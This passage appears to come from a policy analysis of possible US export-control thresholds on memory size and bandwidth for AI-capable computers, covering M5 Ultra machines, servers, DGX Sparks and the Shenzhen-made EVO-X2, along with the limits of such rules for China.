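A limit that combined memory size and bandwidth would be more precise. One set at 256 GB and 1 TB/s would cover the larger M5 Ultra machines but not gaming cards. However, it would miss the one-processor server, which has a bandwidth of 0.61 TB/s. Lowering the bandwidth threshold to 0.6 TB/s would include that server, but also servers that companies buy for databases and websites. Server memory comes in separate modules, so BIS would have to restrict those too, or a buyer could import a server without memory and add it later. The limit would still not cover DGX Sparks, because each has only 128 GB.

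Such a rule would also have limited effect inside China, where companies already make their own memory and server processors. GMKtec, which sells the 128 GB EVO-X2, is based in Shenzhen, so requiring an export license for the AMD chip inside it would disrupt production for customers everywhere. Export rules don't apply to a machine bought and used in the United States.
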